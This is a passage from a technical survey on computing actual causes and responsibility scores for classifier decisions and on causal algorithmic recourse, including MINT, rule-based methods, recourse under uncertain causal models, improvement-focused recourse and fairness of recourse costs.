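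Listing all solutions can take too much time or memory. *From Checking to Inference* (Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) avoids this with MaxSAT, adding a soft clause for each candidate variable that favors keeping its actual value. The optimal solution gives a smallest cause within the candidate set. The paper also presents a version as an integer linear program, a MILP in which all variables are whole numbers. Both versions answered all 224 queries on the larger models, which had up to 8,207 variables, within about 100 seconds per query. The older method answered 187, with a limit of two hours per query. A third version finds a cause without being given a candidate, and it answered 63 of 67 queries on large models. These models, too, came from security, safety and accident investigation or were artificial.

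A hard-voting forest should fit these encodings, since its threshold tests, tree votes and majority vote are all true-or-false variables. A ReLU network does not fit the SAT version directly, because its units take numeric values rather than true-or-false ones.

### Responsibility scores

A list of causes doesn't say which ones matter most. Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility in 2004, which is lower the more other variables a cause depends on. Bertossi and Reyes (2021), in *Answer-Set Programs for Reasoning about Counterfactual Interventions and Responsibility Scores for Classification*, use a version of it for classifiers. For each feature, they look for a contingency set. This is a set of other features that we can change without altering the decision, but after which changing the feature in question does alter it. If the smallest such set has k members, the feature's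 score is

1/(1 + k).

A feature with no contingency set scores 0. For the applicant with a guarantor and savings, each feature scores ½, because the other has to change too. For the second lender's refused applicant, savings and guarantor each score 1, and the job scores 0.

Here the contingency set contains features that change, whereas Halpern's 2015 definition only freezes variables. The guarantor and savings therefore count as two separate causes with a score of ½ each, instead of one joint cause. The score also doesn't depend on internal variables, so it is the same for all four classifiers in the table.

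Bertossi (2020), in *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*, notes that the features with the highest score are exactly those that change in some counterfactual with the fewest changes. If such a counterfactual changes three features, each must be changed together with the other two, so each scores ⅓. No feature can score higher, since that would require a counterfactual with fewer changes. Any exact method that minimises the number of changed features (L0) therefore also yields the maximum score.

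Bertossi and Reyes compute the scores with an answer-set program, a set of logical rules whose solutions a solver can list. The rules change one feature at a time and classify the result, stopping when the class changes. Each solution describes one counterfactual. Extra constraints can exclude impossible cases or keep only the counterfactuals with the fewest changes. A user can also ask whether a feature changes in every solution or only in some.

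Their example is a naive Bayes classifier that decides whether to play tennis. On a rainy, hot day with normal humidity and weak wind, it gives playing a score of 0.021 and not playing a score of 0.005. Changing the humidity to high halves the first score and quadruples the second, which reverses the decision, so humidity has a responsibility of 1.

The program can contain the classifier's own rules and probabilities if the user has full access to the model. If the user can only query the classifier, the program can call it as an external function. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, confirms that the input–output relation is enough to define the score, but adds that computing it is intractable even with yes-or-no features.

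The 2026 paper also connects responsibility to Reiter's theory of diagnosis, where the variables can represent internal components. In one example, an AND gate feeds an OR gate whose other input is 1, yet the circuit outputs 0. Only a fault in the OR gate can explain this, so the OR gate has a responsibility of 1 and the AND gate has a responsibility of 0. For classifiers, however, Bertossi assumes that the gates work correctly, and only the input features can be causes.

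### Image classifiers

Chockler and Halpern treat each pixel as a variable that no other pixel affects, and the label as a function of all the pixels. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) uses the same kind of model for neural networks and describes the equation for the output as unknown. When the pixels are independent, the actual causes of a label are again its contrastive explanations.

Chockler and Halpern require an explanation to be more than a cause. If every image is considered possible, the pixel values in an explanation must form an abductive explanation, and at least one of those values must be part of an actual cause. They prove that when pixels are independent, the first condition implies the second, provided some image gets a different label.

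A stricter definition, which Mothilal and colleagues used in 2021, requires an explanation to contain a whole cause. Suppose a classifier labels an image "active" if any of three pixels is on, and all three are on. Each pixel alone guarantees the label, so Chockler and Halpern accept three separate explanations. The only actual cause is the three pixels together, so the stricter definition accepts only the full set. Chockler and Halpern reasonably object that a cat's ears and nose may be enough to explain the label "cat", even if its tail and hind paws would also have been enough.

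A guarantee over every possible image is hard to satisfy, so they also allow explanations that hold with a stated probability. This causes a problem for rare conditions. Most brain scans show no tumour, so almost any single pixel could pass as a good explanation for "no tumour". They propose taking the probabilities from patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring them to be very close to 1.

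These definitions don't require access to the classifier's internals, and existing tools apply them through queries. For example, *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) looks for several explanations of the same label. But exact computation is intractable. According to Chockler and Halpern, existing black-box tools rank the pixels and then build an approximate explanation greedily, which is a heuristic search by the standard used here.

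### All causes of a network's prediction

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) gives a method for computing every minimal actual cause of a neural network's prediction, with proof. The method requires the network's weights and, because one feature can affect another, a causal model of its yes-or-no features. For each candidate set of features, starting with the smallest, the method reverses their values and calculates an interval that contains every output the network could give, whichever other features are frozen.

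If the whole interval preserves the original decision, they discard all the choices of features to freeze at once. If the whole interval reverses it, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise they pick one feature and recalculate the interval with and without freezing it. In their example, a network rates a loan applicant as high-risk if its score is at least 0.5. Giving the applicant a guarantor produces an interval from 0.35 to 0.83, which includes scores on both sides of that threshold. After they split on one feature, both new intervals are at or above 0.5, so the lack of a guarantor is not a cause by itself.

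They tested the method on artificial causal models and networks with four hidden layers, with a limit of 180 seconds per prediction. The method completed every run with up to 28 features, while trying all combinations worked only up to 20. A heuristic from *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) finished no runs with 16 or more features. Ibrahim and Pretschner's integer-programming approach had succeeded on models with thousands of variables, but when extended to include the network, it failed on 89% of runs with 8 features and on all runs with 10 or more.

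More than two-thirds of the completed runs had several minimal causes, so a method that returns only one would often have missed some. Strobel and colleagues use the weights to calculate the intervals, but they never freeze a hidden unit. If x₁ and x₂ are independent features, their method gives the same causes for "x₁ or B" as for "x₁ or x₂".

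## What changes when altering one feature alters others?

For the refused applicant with income 40 and debt 30, the nearest counterfactual has income just past 50 and debt 20, a total scaled change of 0.3. But under the causal equation used earlier, debt falls by half of any rise in income, so raising income to 60 is enough by itself. This is a scaled change of 0.2, and it lowers debt to 20. The resulting case is 0.4 from the original, farther than the nearest counterfactual, but the applicant has to change less to reach it.

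Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), two of whom also developed MACE, argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that a nearest counterfactual shows people where they need to get to, but not how to get there. Earlier work on recourse recommended the differences between the original case and the nearest counterfactual as actions. This assumes that changing those features leaves all the others unchanged, and that a shorter distance means less effort.

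Advice based on these assumptions can recommend too large a change, as in the example above, or too small a one. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender that approves applicants whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1. An applicant with income 1 and spending 0.5 would need 0.5 more income if spending stayed fixed. But if spending rises by α for each extra unit of income, the gap grows by only 1 − α per unit, so the applicant needs 0.5/(1 − α) more income, or 1.25 when α = 0.6. If α is 1 or more, no raise is large enough.

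### When acting on a counterfactual works

Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes in a counterfactual produces that counterfactual, in general, only if the altered features don't affect any others. In that case, only the altered features change, because the causes of the others stay the same. If an altered feature does affect another, the other feature's equation usually gives it a new value, and the person's features don't match the counterfactual.

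The different case may still get approval, but this is no longer certain. If the first applicant raises income just past 80, expecting debt to stay at 30, debt falls to about 10 and the lender still approves. Now suppose that people borrow more as they earn more, and that an applicant with income 40 and debt 15 has debt = 0.5 × income − 5. The nearest counterfactual raises income just past 50 and leaves debt at 15. But at an income of 51, the applicant's debt is 20.5, and the lender refuses.

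This applicant could also turn down the extra credit and keep debt at 15. That is a second intervention, on debt, and it makes the counterfactual reachable. Karimi and colleagues point out that holding a feature still can take effort, which an ordinary distance doesn't count. The cost function in their own experiments doesn't count it either, because it measures only the size of each change, and keeping debt at 15 is a change of zero. Adding a fixed penalty for every feature the person intervenes on would fix this.

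### The cheapest intervention

Instead of the nearest counterfactual, Karimi and colleagues look for the cheapest set of interventions A that changes the decision:

minimise cost(A) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x₀),

where x′ is the case that results when a person with features x₀ carries out A. Further constraints keep the actions feasible and the resulting case plausible. They call this recourse through minimal interventions, or MINT.

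Computing x′ takes three steps, which come from the work of Judea Pearl:

1. Abduction: work out the background factors from the person's actual features.
2. Action: replace the equation of each feature in A with its new value.
3. Prediction: solve the changed equations, causes before effects, using the background factors from the first step.

In their main example, a lender approves when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches 225,000 dollars. The applicant earns 75,000 and has a balance of 25,000, so the score is 200,000. People in this example save 30% of their salary:

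balance = 0.3 × salary + u.

Abduction gives u = 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. The action sets salary to 85,000. Prediction then gives a balance of 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000, so the score is 85,000 + 140,000 = 225,000.

The three steps reduce to a single equation in an additive noise model, where each feature is a function gᵢ of its causes plus a background factor uᵢ. Abduction subtracts the old value of gᵢ from the feature to get uᵢ, and prediction adds uᵢ to the new value of gᵢ. So

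xᵢ′ = xᵢ + δᵢ if the person intervenes on feature i,  
xᵢ′ = xᵢ + gᵢ(new causes) − gᵢ(old causes) otherwise,

where δᵢ is the size of the change. For the balance, this is 25,000 + 25,500 − 22,500 = 28,000, as before. The background factor has dropped out.

Other kinds of equations also work, provided that a person's features uniquely determine the background factors. The method also assumes that no hidden factor affects two features, and that the background factors stay the same after the action. Plečko and colleagues question the last assumption. A student who fails an exam, attends office hours and tries again has the same ability on the second attempt but may have slept more or less.

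### What the salary example shows about cost

Each extra dollar of salary adds 2.5 points to the score, 1 directly and 1.5 through the balance. The applicant is 25,000 points short, so either a $10,000 raise or an extra $5,000 in the balance is enough. Either change would bring the score to exactly 225,000, so it would have to be slightly larger if the lender required a score above 225,000.

In dollars, the balance change is half the size of the raise. Yet Karimi and colleagues report that it costs about twice as much. The reason is that they divide each change by the range of its feature, and salaries vary much more than balances. Suppose salaries span 200,000 and balances 60,000, which is roughly what their equations for generating the data would produce:

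| What the applicant does | Resulting salary and balance | Size in dollars | Size divided by range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises salary by 10,000 | 85,000 and 28,000 | 10,000 | 0.05 |
| Adds 5,000 to the balance | 75,000 and 30,000 | 5,000 | 0.083 |
| Raises salary by 25,000 and holds the balance | 100,000 and 25,000 | 25,000 | 0.125 |

Relative to these ranges, the balance change is 1.67 times as large as the raise. It would be twice as large if the range of salaries were four times the range of balances.

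Karimi and colleagues also prove that the minimum-cost intervention never has a higher cost than acting on the nearest counterfactual, if both are feasible and change the decision. This holds for any cost function, because acting on the counterfactual is one of the options in the minimisation. How much lower the cost is, if at all, depends on the cost function. If cost is the number of dollars, the minimum-cost intervention is to add $5,000 to the balance. This is also the nearest counterfactual, so using the causal model doesn't reduce the cost.

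Dividing by the range measures how large a change is compared with the differences between people, but not how hard the change is to make. Some applicants would find it easier to save another 5,000 than to earn another 10,000 a year. The cost also leaves out the extra 3,000 in savings because the equation treats it as automatic, although the applicant still has to put that money aside.

### Adding the causal equations to the solver's formula

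To let a solver choose the interventions, we can give each feature a true-or-false variable sᵢ, which is true if the person intervenes on it, and add the constraint

(sᵢ and xᵢ′ = xᵢ + δᵢ) or  
(not sᵢ and xᵢ′ = xᵢ + gᵢ(new causes) − gᵢ(old causes)).

The person's current features are known numbers, so the constraint is linear whenever gᵢ is linear. For the balance, the second line becomes balance′ = 2,500 + 0.3 × salary′. The classifier's characteristic formula is the same but now applies to x′. A limit on the cost of the interventions replaces the limit on distance, and MACE's binary search can run on the new limit. Karimi and colleagues solved their examples by extending MACE's code, though they note that gradient and evolutionary searches could use the same equation.

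Suppose the solver tests a cost limit of 0.049 in the salary example, with the ranges in the table. If the applicant intervenes only on salary, the raise can be at most 9,800, which adds 24,500 points. If the applicant intervenes only on the balance, it can rise by at most 2,940 dollars, which adds 14,700 points. If the applicant intervenes on both, salary no longer affects the balance, and the largest gain comes from using the whole limit on the balance, which again adds 14,700 points. None of these reaches 25,000, so the formula is unsatisfiable, and no successful intervention costs 0.049 or less.

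The causal equations can be nonlinear. An equation fitted as a decision tree or a ReLU network can be encoded the same way as a classifier of that type. The proof depends on the causal equations as well as the classifier, so an error in the equations can make the recommended action fail.

A looser alternative keeps the ordinary search for a near counterfactual and adds a penalty when a feature departs from the value given by its causal equation. Karimi and colleagues object that this penalises interventions, because setting a feature from outside makes it depart from its equation. The search then favours changing features that have no causes in the model, which are often birthplace, age and gender.

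### What a person can change

Without causal effects, a feature changes only if the person changes it. Once features affect each other, Karimi and colleagues distinguish three types:

| Type | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable | Race | No intervention on the feature or on any of its causes |
| Changeable but not actionable | Credit score | No intervention on the feature itself |
| Actionable | Bank balance | Intervention allowed, perhaps under conditions |

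The constraint for a credit score is "not sᵢ", which forbids changing the score directly. The score's equation still applies, so the score can rise when the person pays off a debt. For an immutable feature, the constraints also forbid changing its causes, so the person cannot alter it indirectly.

The second type makes a large difference to the applicant with income 40 and debt 30 who can't reduce debt directly. When we fixed debt at 30, the applicant had to raise income past 80 to get approval, at a cost of 0.4. If debt is changeable but not actionable, an income of 60 is enough, at a cost of 0.2.

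Changing an actionable feature may be possible only under certain conditions, which can be added to the solver as constraints. For example, a person on a temporary visa may be unable to apply for credit, and a patient may be able to have heart surgery only after medication has controlled their blood pressure. The surgery condition depends on the order of the actions, which a plain set of interventions doesn't specify. One action can also affect several features, as when a new job changes both income and length of employment. Karimi and colleagues leave such joint interventions to later work.

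### Replacing and additive interventions

The interventions so far replace a feature's equation with a fixed value. This suits some actions. Moving a rice paddy 100 metres uphill makes it about 1°C cooler, and a climate-controlled greenhouse would cancel that effect. But an applicant who borrows money from family to raise their bank balance doesn't stop saving 30% of their salary. That is an additive intervention, which adds to the feature and leaves its equation in place:

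xᵢ′ = xᵢ + δᵢ + gᵢ(new causes) − gᵢ(old causes).

Suppose the applicant raises salary by 5,000 and borrows 2,500. The raise adds 1,500 to the balance and the loan adds 2,500, for a balance of 29,000 and a score of 80,000 + 145,000 = 225,000. If we modelled the loan as a replacing intervention, the balance would be 27,500 and the score only 217,500, a refusal. (The lender's rule ignores the debt to the family.)

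Sometimes only one kind of intervention is possible. An insulin injection adds to the insulin in a patient's blood but can't switch off the body's own regulation. Karimi and colleagues say the choice of intervention depends on what the feature means, and that someone has to make it before the solver runs.

### A test on German credit records

Karimi and colleagues also tried MINT on German Credit, a dataset of bank customers labelled as good or bad risks. In their causal model, gender and age affect the amount of credit, and the amount affects the repayment period. Gender cannot change, age can only rise, the amount is actionable, and the period can change but is not actionable. They fitted the causal equations by linear regression and trained two classifiers, a logistic regression and a decision tree.

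The classifier classifies one customer, a 32-year-old man with $1,938 of credit over 24 months, as risky. His nearest counterfactual differs only in his age, which is 38, so following it as a recommendation means waiting six years. MINT recommends waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which shortens the repayment period to 22 months through the causal equation. Karimi and colleagues calculate that this takes 42% less effort. That figure assumes that waiting a year takes as much effort as giving up about $320 of credit. A customer who needed the full amount might weigh the two quite differently.

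For 50 customers whom the classifiers had put in the unfavourable class, the cost of the actions from earlier methods was on average 39% higher than MINT's with the logistic regression and 65% higher with the decision tree. MINT minimises the same cost function that the comparison uses, so it could hardly have done worse than the earlier methods. The size of the difference is informative, but it depends on the fitted equations, because the experiment used them to calculate each action's effects rather than observing customers who followed the advice.

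### Causal rules in answer-set programs

Bertossi's answer-set programs could already include knowledge about which cases are possible. A group led from the University of Texas at Dallas also uses answer-set programming to model causal effects and plan the order of the actions. Their framework, *CoGS* (Dasgupta, Arias and colleagues, 2024), uses one list of rules for when the classifier rejects someone and another for how features affect each other. If the classifier doesn't already consist of rules, a rule learner called FOLD-SE fits the first list to its predictions. FOLD-SE can also propose rules for the second list, but a person has to approve them because its proposed rules can reflect correlations rather than causes.

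In one CoGS example, a bank rejects anyone with a balance below $60,000 or a credit score below 600. John has a balance of $40,000, a debt of $5,000 and a score of 599. He can't change his credit score directly, but a causal rule links having no debt to a higher score. CoGS therefore recommends that he raise his balance to $60,000 and clear his debt. Clearing the debt then causes his score to rise to 620.

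A solver called s(CASP) finds such a plan by working backward from the query "John is not rejected". Every intermediate case must satisfy the causal rules. The search can begin with plans of one step and allow longer plans only if it finds none. Dasgupta and colleagues criticise MINT for returning a set of simultaneous actions, when in practice one action may have to come before another.

These rules contain less information than a structural causal model. s(CASP) treats "if" as "if and only if" when it answers negated queries. Dasgupta (2025), in *Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP*, similarly defines P as a cause of Q if Q is true whenever P is true and false whenever P is false. This condition still holds when P and Q are swapped, so it can't distinguish a cause from its effect. The list of allowed actions has to supply the direction, for instance by allowing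 John to change his debt but not his score. In one of Dasgupta's examples, changing a man's relationship from "unmarried" to "husband" causes his marital status to become "married", but the reverse order would make equal sense because the link is a matter of definition. The rules also have no background factors, so no abduction step carries over what is particular to John.

### What the rule-based methods guarantee

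An earlier program from the group, C3G (Dasgupta, Shakerin and colleagues, 2024), counted every changed feature toward a counterfactual's cost, including those that changed automatically because of others. *MC3G* (Dasgupta, Halim and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which counts only the person's own actions, as MINT does. On German Credit, the lowest L1 cost of a counterfactual fell from 3.334 to 2.334, and the number of counted changes fell from four to three. Dasgupta and colleagues describe the new counterfactuals as closer, but a drop of exactly 1 suggests that the recommendation may be the same and that one automatic change is no longer counted.

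MACE's counterfactuals obeyed MC3G's causal rules in 80% of cases on the US census records and 20% on German Credit. DiCE's obeyed them in 80% of cases on both datasets. MC3G's own counterfactuals always obeyed them, because it discards any candidate that breaks a rule.

MC3G checks each case in a list of candidates against both sets of rules and keeps the valid one that takes the least effort to reach. This gives the true minimum among the listed cases, but only for the fitted rules. In the experiments with CoGS, the FOLD-SE rules gave the same result as the original classifiers on 90% to 96% of census cases and 82% to 85% of German Credit cases.

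Listing every case also takes a lot of computation. *P2C* (Dasgupta, Halim and colleagues, 2025) first finds the counterfactual that requires the least change, then plans a path to it. The census records had about 11.2 million possible cases, and German Credit had 13,200. Merging values that no rule distinguishes reduced these to 6.4 million and 2,640. The average time to find a counterfactual fell from 186 to 108 milliseconds for the census records and from 262 to 74 milliseconds for German Credit. Planning a path can take much longer. On German Credit, CoGS took 9 seconds on average when the categorical features averaged 2.2 values each, and 28 seconds when they averaged 2.6.

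### Causal work in 2026

The exact method of Strobel and colleagues, described in the previous section, finds the causes of a prediction but not the easiest way to change it. Research on causal recourse in 2026 also used methods other than solvers. For example, in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) use gradient search to look for actions that work under several possible causal models, and check the results by sampling.

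*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit formula for the action with the best trade-off between score and penalty, so no search is needed. The formula is based on each feature's total effect on the score. It assumes a linear score, linear causal effects, additive interventions and a penalty that grows with the square of each change. In the salary example, the total effects are 2.5 points per dollar of salary and 5 per dollar of balance.

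They also ask whether an action improves the outcome the score is meant to predict, such as whether the applicant repays the loan. Someone might raise their credit score by opening dummy credit card accounts without becoming any more likely to repay. The characteristic formula describes only the classifier's decision, so it can't be used to tell this apart from real improvement. To rule out such actions, a solver would need another causal equation, for repayment, and a constraint that the action must improve it.

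## What can be promised when the causal model is only estimated?

A classifier's parameters don't include the causal equations, so someone usually has to estimate them from data. Even unlimited data may not be enough to get them right.

### Two sets of equations that fit the same data

An example from Plečko and colleagues, recast as a loan decision, shows why. A lender approves applicants whose savings score W is at least 1. Let X be 1 for people who have taken a budgeting course and 0 for everyone else, and let U be a background factor that follows a normal distribution with mean 0. Two models could connect them:

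In Model A, W = X + U. In Model B, W = U if X = 0, and W = 1 − U if X = 1.

Since U and −U have the same distribution, the two models give the same distribution of scores in each group, whether people took the course or not. A randomised trial couldn't distinguish the models either, because it would show each participant's score only with the course or only without it.

Suppose an applicant hasn't taken the course and has a score of 0.5, so U is 0.5. Under model A, the course raises the score to 1.5 and the lender approves. Under model B, the course leaves the score at 0.5 and the lender refuses. The predictions differ even though both models have the same causal graph (the diagram of which variables affect which) and the lender knows its own rule exactly. To find out which model is right, we would have to observe the same applicant with and without the course in otherwise identical circumstances.

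### No guarantee without the true equations

*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar pair of models to prove that nobody can, in general, guarantee recourse without the true equations, whatever the amount or type of data. In its example, the two models' predictions for one feature differ by K, which can be any positive whole number, so the possible error has no upper limit. Even the true equations don't always determine what an action would change for a given person, because several values of the background factors may fit that person.

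The result doesn't apply to actions that affect no other feature. Raising the first applicant's income past 80 is also safe, because the lender then approves the loan regardless of debt. This raise is twice as large as the raise to 60, which relies on the debt equation.

### Requiring a safety margin

Karimi and colleagues propose two ways to proceed without a guarantee. One keeps the additive noise model and assumes that the background factors are normally distributed. Instead of fitting a single function, they use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that becomes narrower as data accumulate. Each plausible function gives a different result for the same action a, so the altered case X(a) is now random. With h for the classifier's score, which must reach 0.5 for approval, they solve

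minimise cost(a) subject to E[h(X(a))] ≥ 0.5 + γ√Var[h(X(a))],

where E is the average over the possible results, Var is their variance and γ sets the safety margin. If an action gives an average score of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, it passes with γ = 1, which requires 0.55, but fails with γ = 2.5, which requires 0.625.

The constraint concerns the average score but also limits the risk of refusal. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability of approval is at least 1 − 1/(1 + γ²), which is 80% for γ = 2 and 86% for γ = 2.5. With γ = 0, the bound is 0. For example, an action that gives a score of 0.9 with probability 45% and 0.2 otherwise has an average of 0.515 and satisfies the constraint, although refusal is more likely than approval.

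These probabilities are valid only if the noise is additive. In the budgeting example, given enough data, the method would select model A and recommend the course with high confidence, even if model B were true.

### Averaging over similar people

The other proposal makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It requires the causal graph and the absence of hidden factors that affect two features at once. Karimi and colleagues replace the individual's own result with an average over people who share every feature that the action can't affect:

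minimise cost(a) subject to E[h(X) | do(a), x_N] ≥ 0.5 + γ√Var[h(X) | do(a), x_N].

Here x_N stands for the person's values of the unaffected features, and do(a) means that everyone in the group carries out the action. Neural networks called conditional variational autoencoders learn from data how each feature varies given its causes.

The group average leaves out how a person's affected features differ from the usual values. In the salary example of the previous section, the applicant earned 75,000, had a balance 2,500 above the usual 30% of salary, and needed a raise of 10,000 to reach a score of 225,000. If this difference, u, averages zero in the group, the average score is 2.5 times the salary, so the group version recommends a raise of 15,000, to 90,000. That raise is too small for someone with the same salary and u = −2,500, who needs 20,000.

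Karimi and colleagues suggest using the individual version when the background factors are mostly lasting facts about the person, and the group version when those factors are circumstances that may change before the next application.

### How often point estimates fail

They built a loan model with seven features, inspired by German Credit, so that they knew the true equations and could measure success. They compared their methods with point estimates, which fit one set of equations and treat it as true. The table gives the share of recommendations that worked under the true equations, followed by the average size of the recommended changes as a percentage of the features' ranges. The safety margin was γ = 2.5.

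| Equations used | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100%, cost 15.8 | 100%, cost 11.0 | 100%, cost 15.2 |
| One linear fit | 19%, cost 15.4 | 80%, cost 11.0 | 94%, cost 15.6 |
| One nonlinear fit | 41%, cost 15.6 | 87%, cost 11.1 | 92%, cost 15.1 |
| Gaussian process | 100%, cost 18.0 | 100%, cost 11.7 | 100%, cost 16.3 |
| Similar people (autoencoders) | 94%, cost 23.7 | 95%, cost 12.0 | 100%, cost 17.9 |

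With logistic regression, four out of five recommendations from the linear fit failed, although the recommended changes were almost as large as the correct ones. Many probably fell just short, because a search for the smallest change stops as soon as the predicted score reaches the threshold. A slight overestimate of the score is then enough for a refusal. An exact solver would have the same problem, because the minimum it proves under the estimated equations leaves no margin for error. For the random forest, the search tried only ten values per feature, which may have left some margin by accident.

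The Gaussian process recommended changes 14% larger than the true equations did with logistic regression, and 6% to 7% larger with the other classifiers. The group version's changes were 50% larger with logistic regression and still failed for 6% of people. In the three-feature tests where the noise was not additive, the group version succeeded every time, compared with 95% for the Gaussian process and 70% for the nonlinear point estimate.

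### When the graph is uncertain too

Both proposals assume the causal graph is known, but several graphs can fit the same data equally well. In an example from Li and colleagues, nobody can tell from the data whether savings reduce a mortgage applicant's debt or debt prevents the applicant from saving. The action that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other. Setting both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both graphs.

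Li and colleagues fit Gaussian processes to every candidate graph, then look for the action that requires the least effort and works under either all the graphs or a chosen share of them. Requiring an action to work under every graph can leave people without a recommendation. In a simulated loan study where applicants couldn't change their savings directly, they found an action that worked under all eight candidate graphs for only 19 of 1,000 applicants. Requiring success under half the graphs raised this to 202.

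Loosening the requirement can also leave fewer people with an action that works. With 20 features in a chain and 20 candidate graphs, requiring success under every graph produced actions for 341 of 1,000 people, and 251 of those actions worked under the true model. Requiring success under 80% of the graphs produced actions for 436 people, but only 184 worked. An action could now fail under up to four graphs, possibly including the true one. A fresh check against the fitted models did not reveal the problem, since all 436 actions passed it.

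### Circumstances that change between attempts

Even with the right equations, the background factors may change between attempts, as with the student who retakes an exam after attending office hours. Plečko and colleagues give that example an equation:

score = office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep,

where office hours is 1 for students who attend and 0 for the rest, the other three factors vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, and the pass mark is 1. A student who scored 0.5 without office hours would score 1.5 with them if nothing else changed. If ability stays the same but stress and sleep are different on the day, the chance of passing works out at only about 57%.

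One approach models how much carries over through the person's rank among people with the same causes, with a parameter τ linking the rank before the action to the rank after it. At τ = 1 the rank stays the same, and at τ = 0 a new rank is drawn at random. Estimating τ requires data on the same people before and after they act, which ordinary records don't provide. Such data are also biased, because only people whom the classifier refused have a reason to act.

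No study appears to have tested causal recommendations by having real applicants follow them and then reapply. Karimi and colleagues and Li and colleagues simulated people's responses. Plečko and colleagues and Avasarala and colleagues also use real datasets, but such datasets don't necessarily include anyone who acted on a recommendation. Tests with learned graphs are also missing. Li and colleagues start from a given set of candidate graphs and don't study how to learn that set from data.

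### Changing the prediction or the outcome

Some actions, like opening dummy credit card accounts, raise a score without improving the outcome it is meant to predict. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) describes an insurer whose classifier gives minivans a lower risk because careful drivers tend to buy them. Buying a minivan to get a better rate doesn't make someone a more careful driver.

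König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, therefore put the real outcome Y into the constraint:

minimise cost(a) subject to P(Y = 1 after a | x₀) ≥ p,

where Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as repaying a loan, x₀ is the person's original case and p is the required confidence. Only actions on causes of Y can help. The classifier no longer appears in the problem, so full model access doesn't help to solve it. A version that averages over similar people needs only a causal graph that includes the outcome, not an equation for it.

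The person still wants the classifier to accept them. Suppose its average score after the action equals p, and it accepts scores above t. If q is the probability of acceptance, the average score is at most q + (1 − q)t, because an accepted score is at most 1 and a refused one at most t. So

q ≥ (p − t)/(1 − t).

With p = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the probability of acceptance is at least 90%. In the version that averages over similar people, an optimal classifier's average score equals p, provided there are no hidden common causes and the new cases resemble ones in the training data. The individual version needs a separate predictor that also uses the person's earlier features and the action.

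In one of their simulations, an employer predicts programming skill partly from activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding more commits (recorded changes to code), which improved almost nobody's skill. The new method recommended a degree or work experience, which did improve skill but took more effort. All the methods used correct causal knowledge in these tests, so the results don't show how well the new method performs with estimated equations.

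An applicant who needs a job now may reasonably prefer the easier action. König and colleagues reply that an employer who promises to accept that action is promising to make a wrong decision, and that without a promise the applicant may act for nothing. They would keep ordinary counterfactuals, which can expose a decision that someone should contest. For example, a person turned away from an event because a classifier links their country of origin to Covid risk needs to know that their origin was the reason, even though it doesn't cause infection.

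### When many people act

If many applicants pad their GitHub profiles, the profiles stop indicating skill, and a classifier retrained on the new data may ignore them. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) calls a recourse method performatively valid if its recommendations still lead to acceptance after such retraining. The paper proves that, without hidden common causes, a method can be invalid only if the recommended actions change effects of the outcome, as padding a profile does, or if who acts and how depends on those effects.

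The second problem can arise even if every recommendation is to get a degree, which is a real cause of skill. In their example, an unobserved trait, autonomy, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A person is qualified if their autonomy exceeds 0.45 with a degree or 0.55 without one. Everyone with a degree has an active GitHub profile, but among people without a degree, only the qualified do. The employer accepts any group in which at least half are qualified. It therefore accepts everyone with a degree, because 55% of them are qualified, and rejects only people with neither a degree nor an active profile.

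The rejected people all have autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they get degrees, only the 18% with autonomy above 0.45 become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, the qualified share among people with degrees falls to about 43%, and the retrained classifier rejects everyone with a degree. König and colleagues prove that this can't happen under some further assumptions, for instance if the relevant background factors are redrawn after the action and the recommendations don't intervene on effects of the outcome.

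König and colleagues also simulated recourse in a model of college grades fitted to real data. After retraining, acceptance fell by nearly 80% among people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse, but didn't change among those who had followed the improvement-focused method. The simulation assigned a lower cost to changing an effect than to changing a cause, so it shows how bad the problem can get but doesn't measure how common it is.

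Avasarala and colleagues give conditions under which a lender can efficiently compute a stable solution that takes people's responses into account, but they assume the causal model is known. Even applicants who really improve may be refused, because a lender with a fixed number of loans may raise its threshold when more applicants qualify.

### Unequal costs between groups

von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, show that a classifier can treat two groups equally by the usual measures and still make recourse harder for one of them. In their example, incomes in both groups are centred on zero, but the standard deviation is 1 in one group and 2 in the other. A bank approves a credit card for incomes above zero, and this rule is always correct. Half of each group gets approved and neither group suffers any errors. Yet the average refused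 applicant needs 0.8 more income in the first group and 1.6 in the second.

The rule also meets counterfactual fairness, a causal criterion requiring that a person would have got the same decision as a member of the other group, because switching groups doubles or halves a person's income but never changes its sign. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore propose separate tests for recourse. The group test compares the average cost of the cheapest successful intervention in each group. The individual test compares each person's cost with what it would have been had they belonged to another group, and these can differ even when the group averages are equal.

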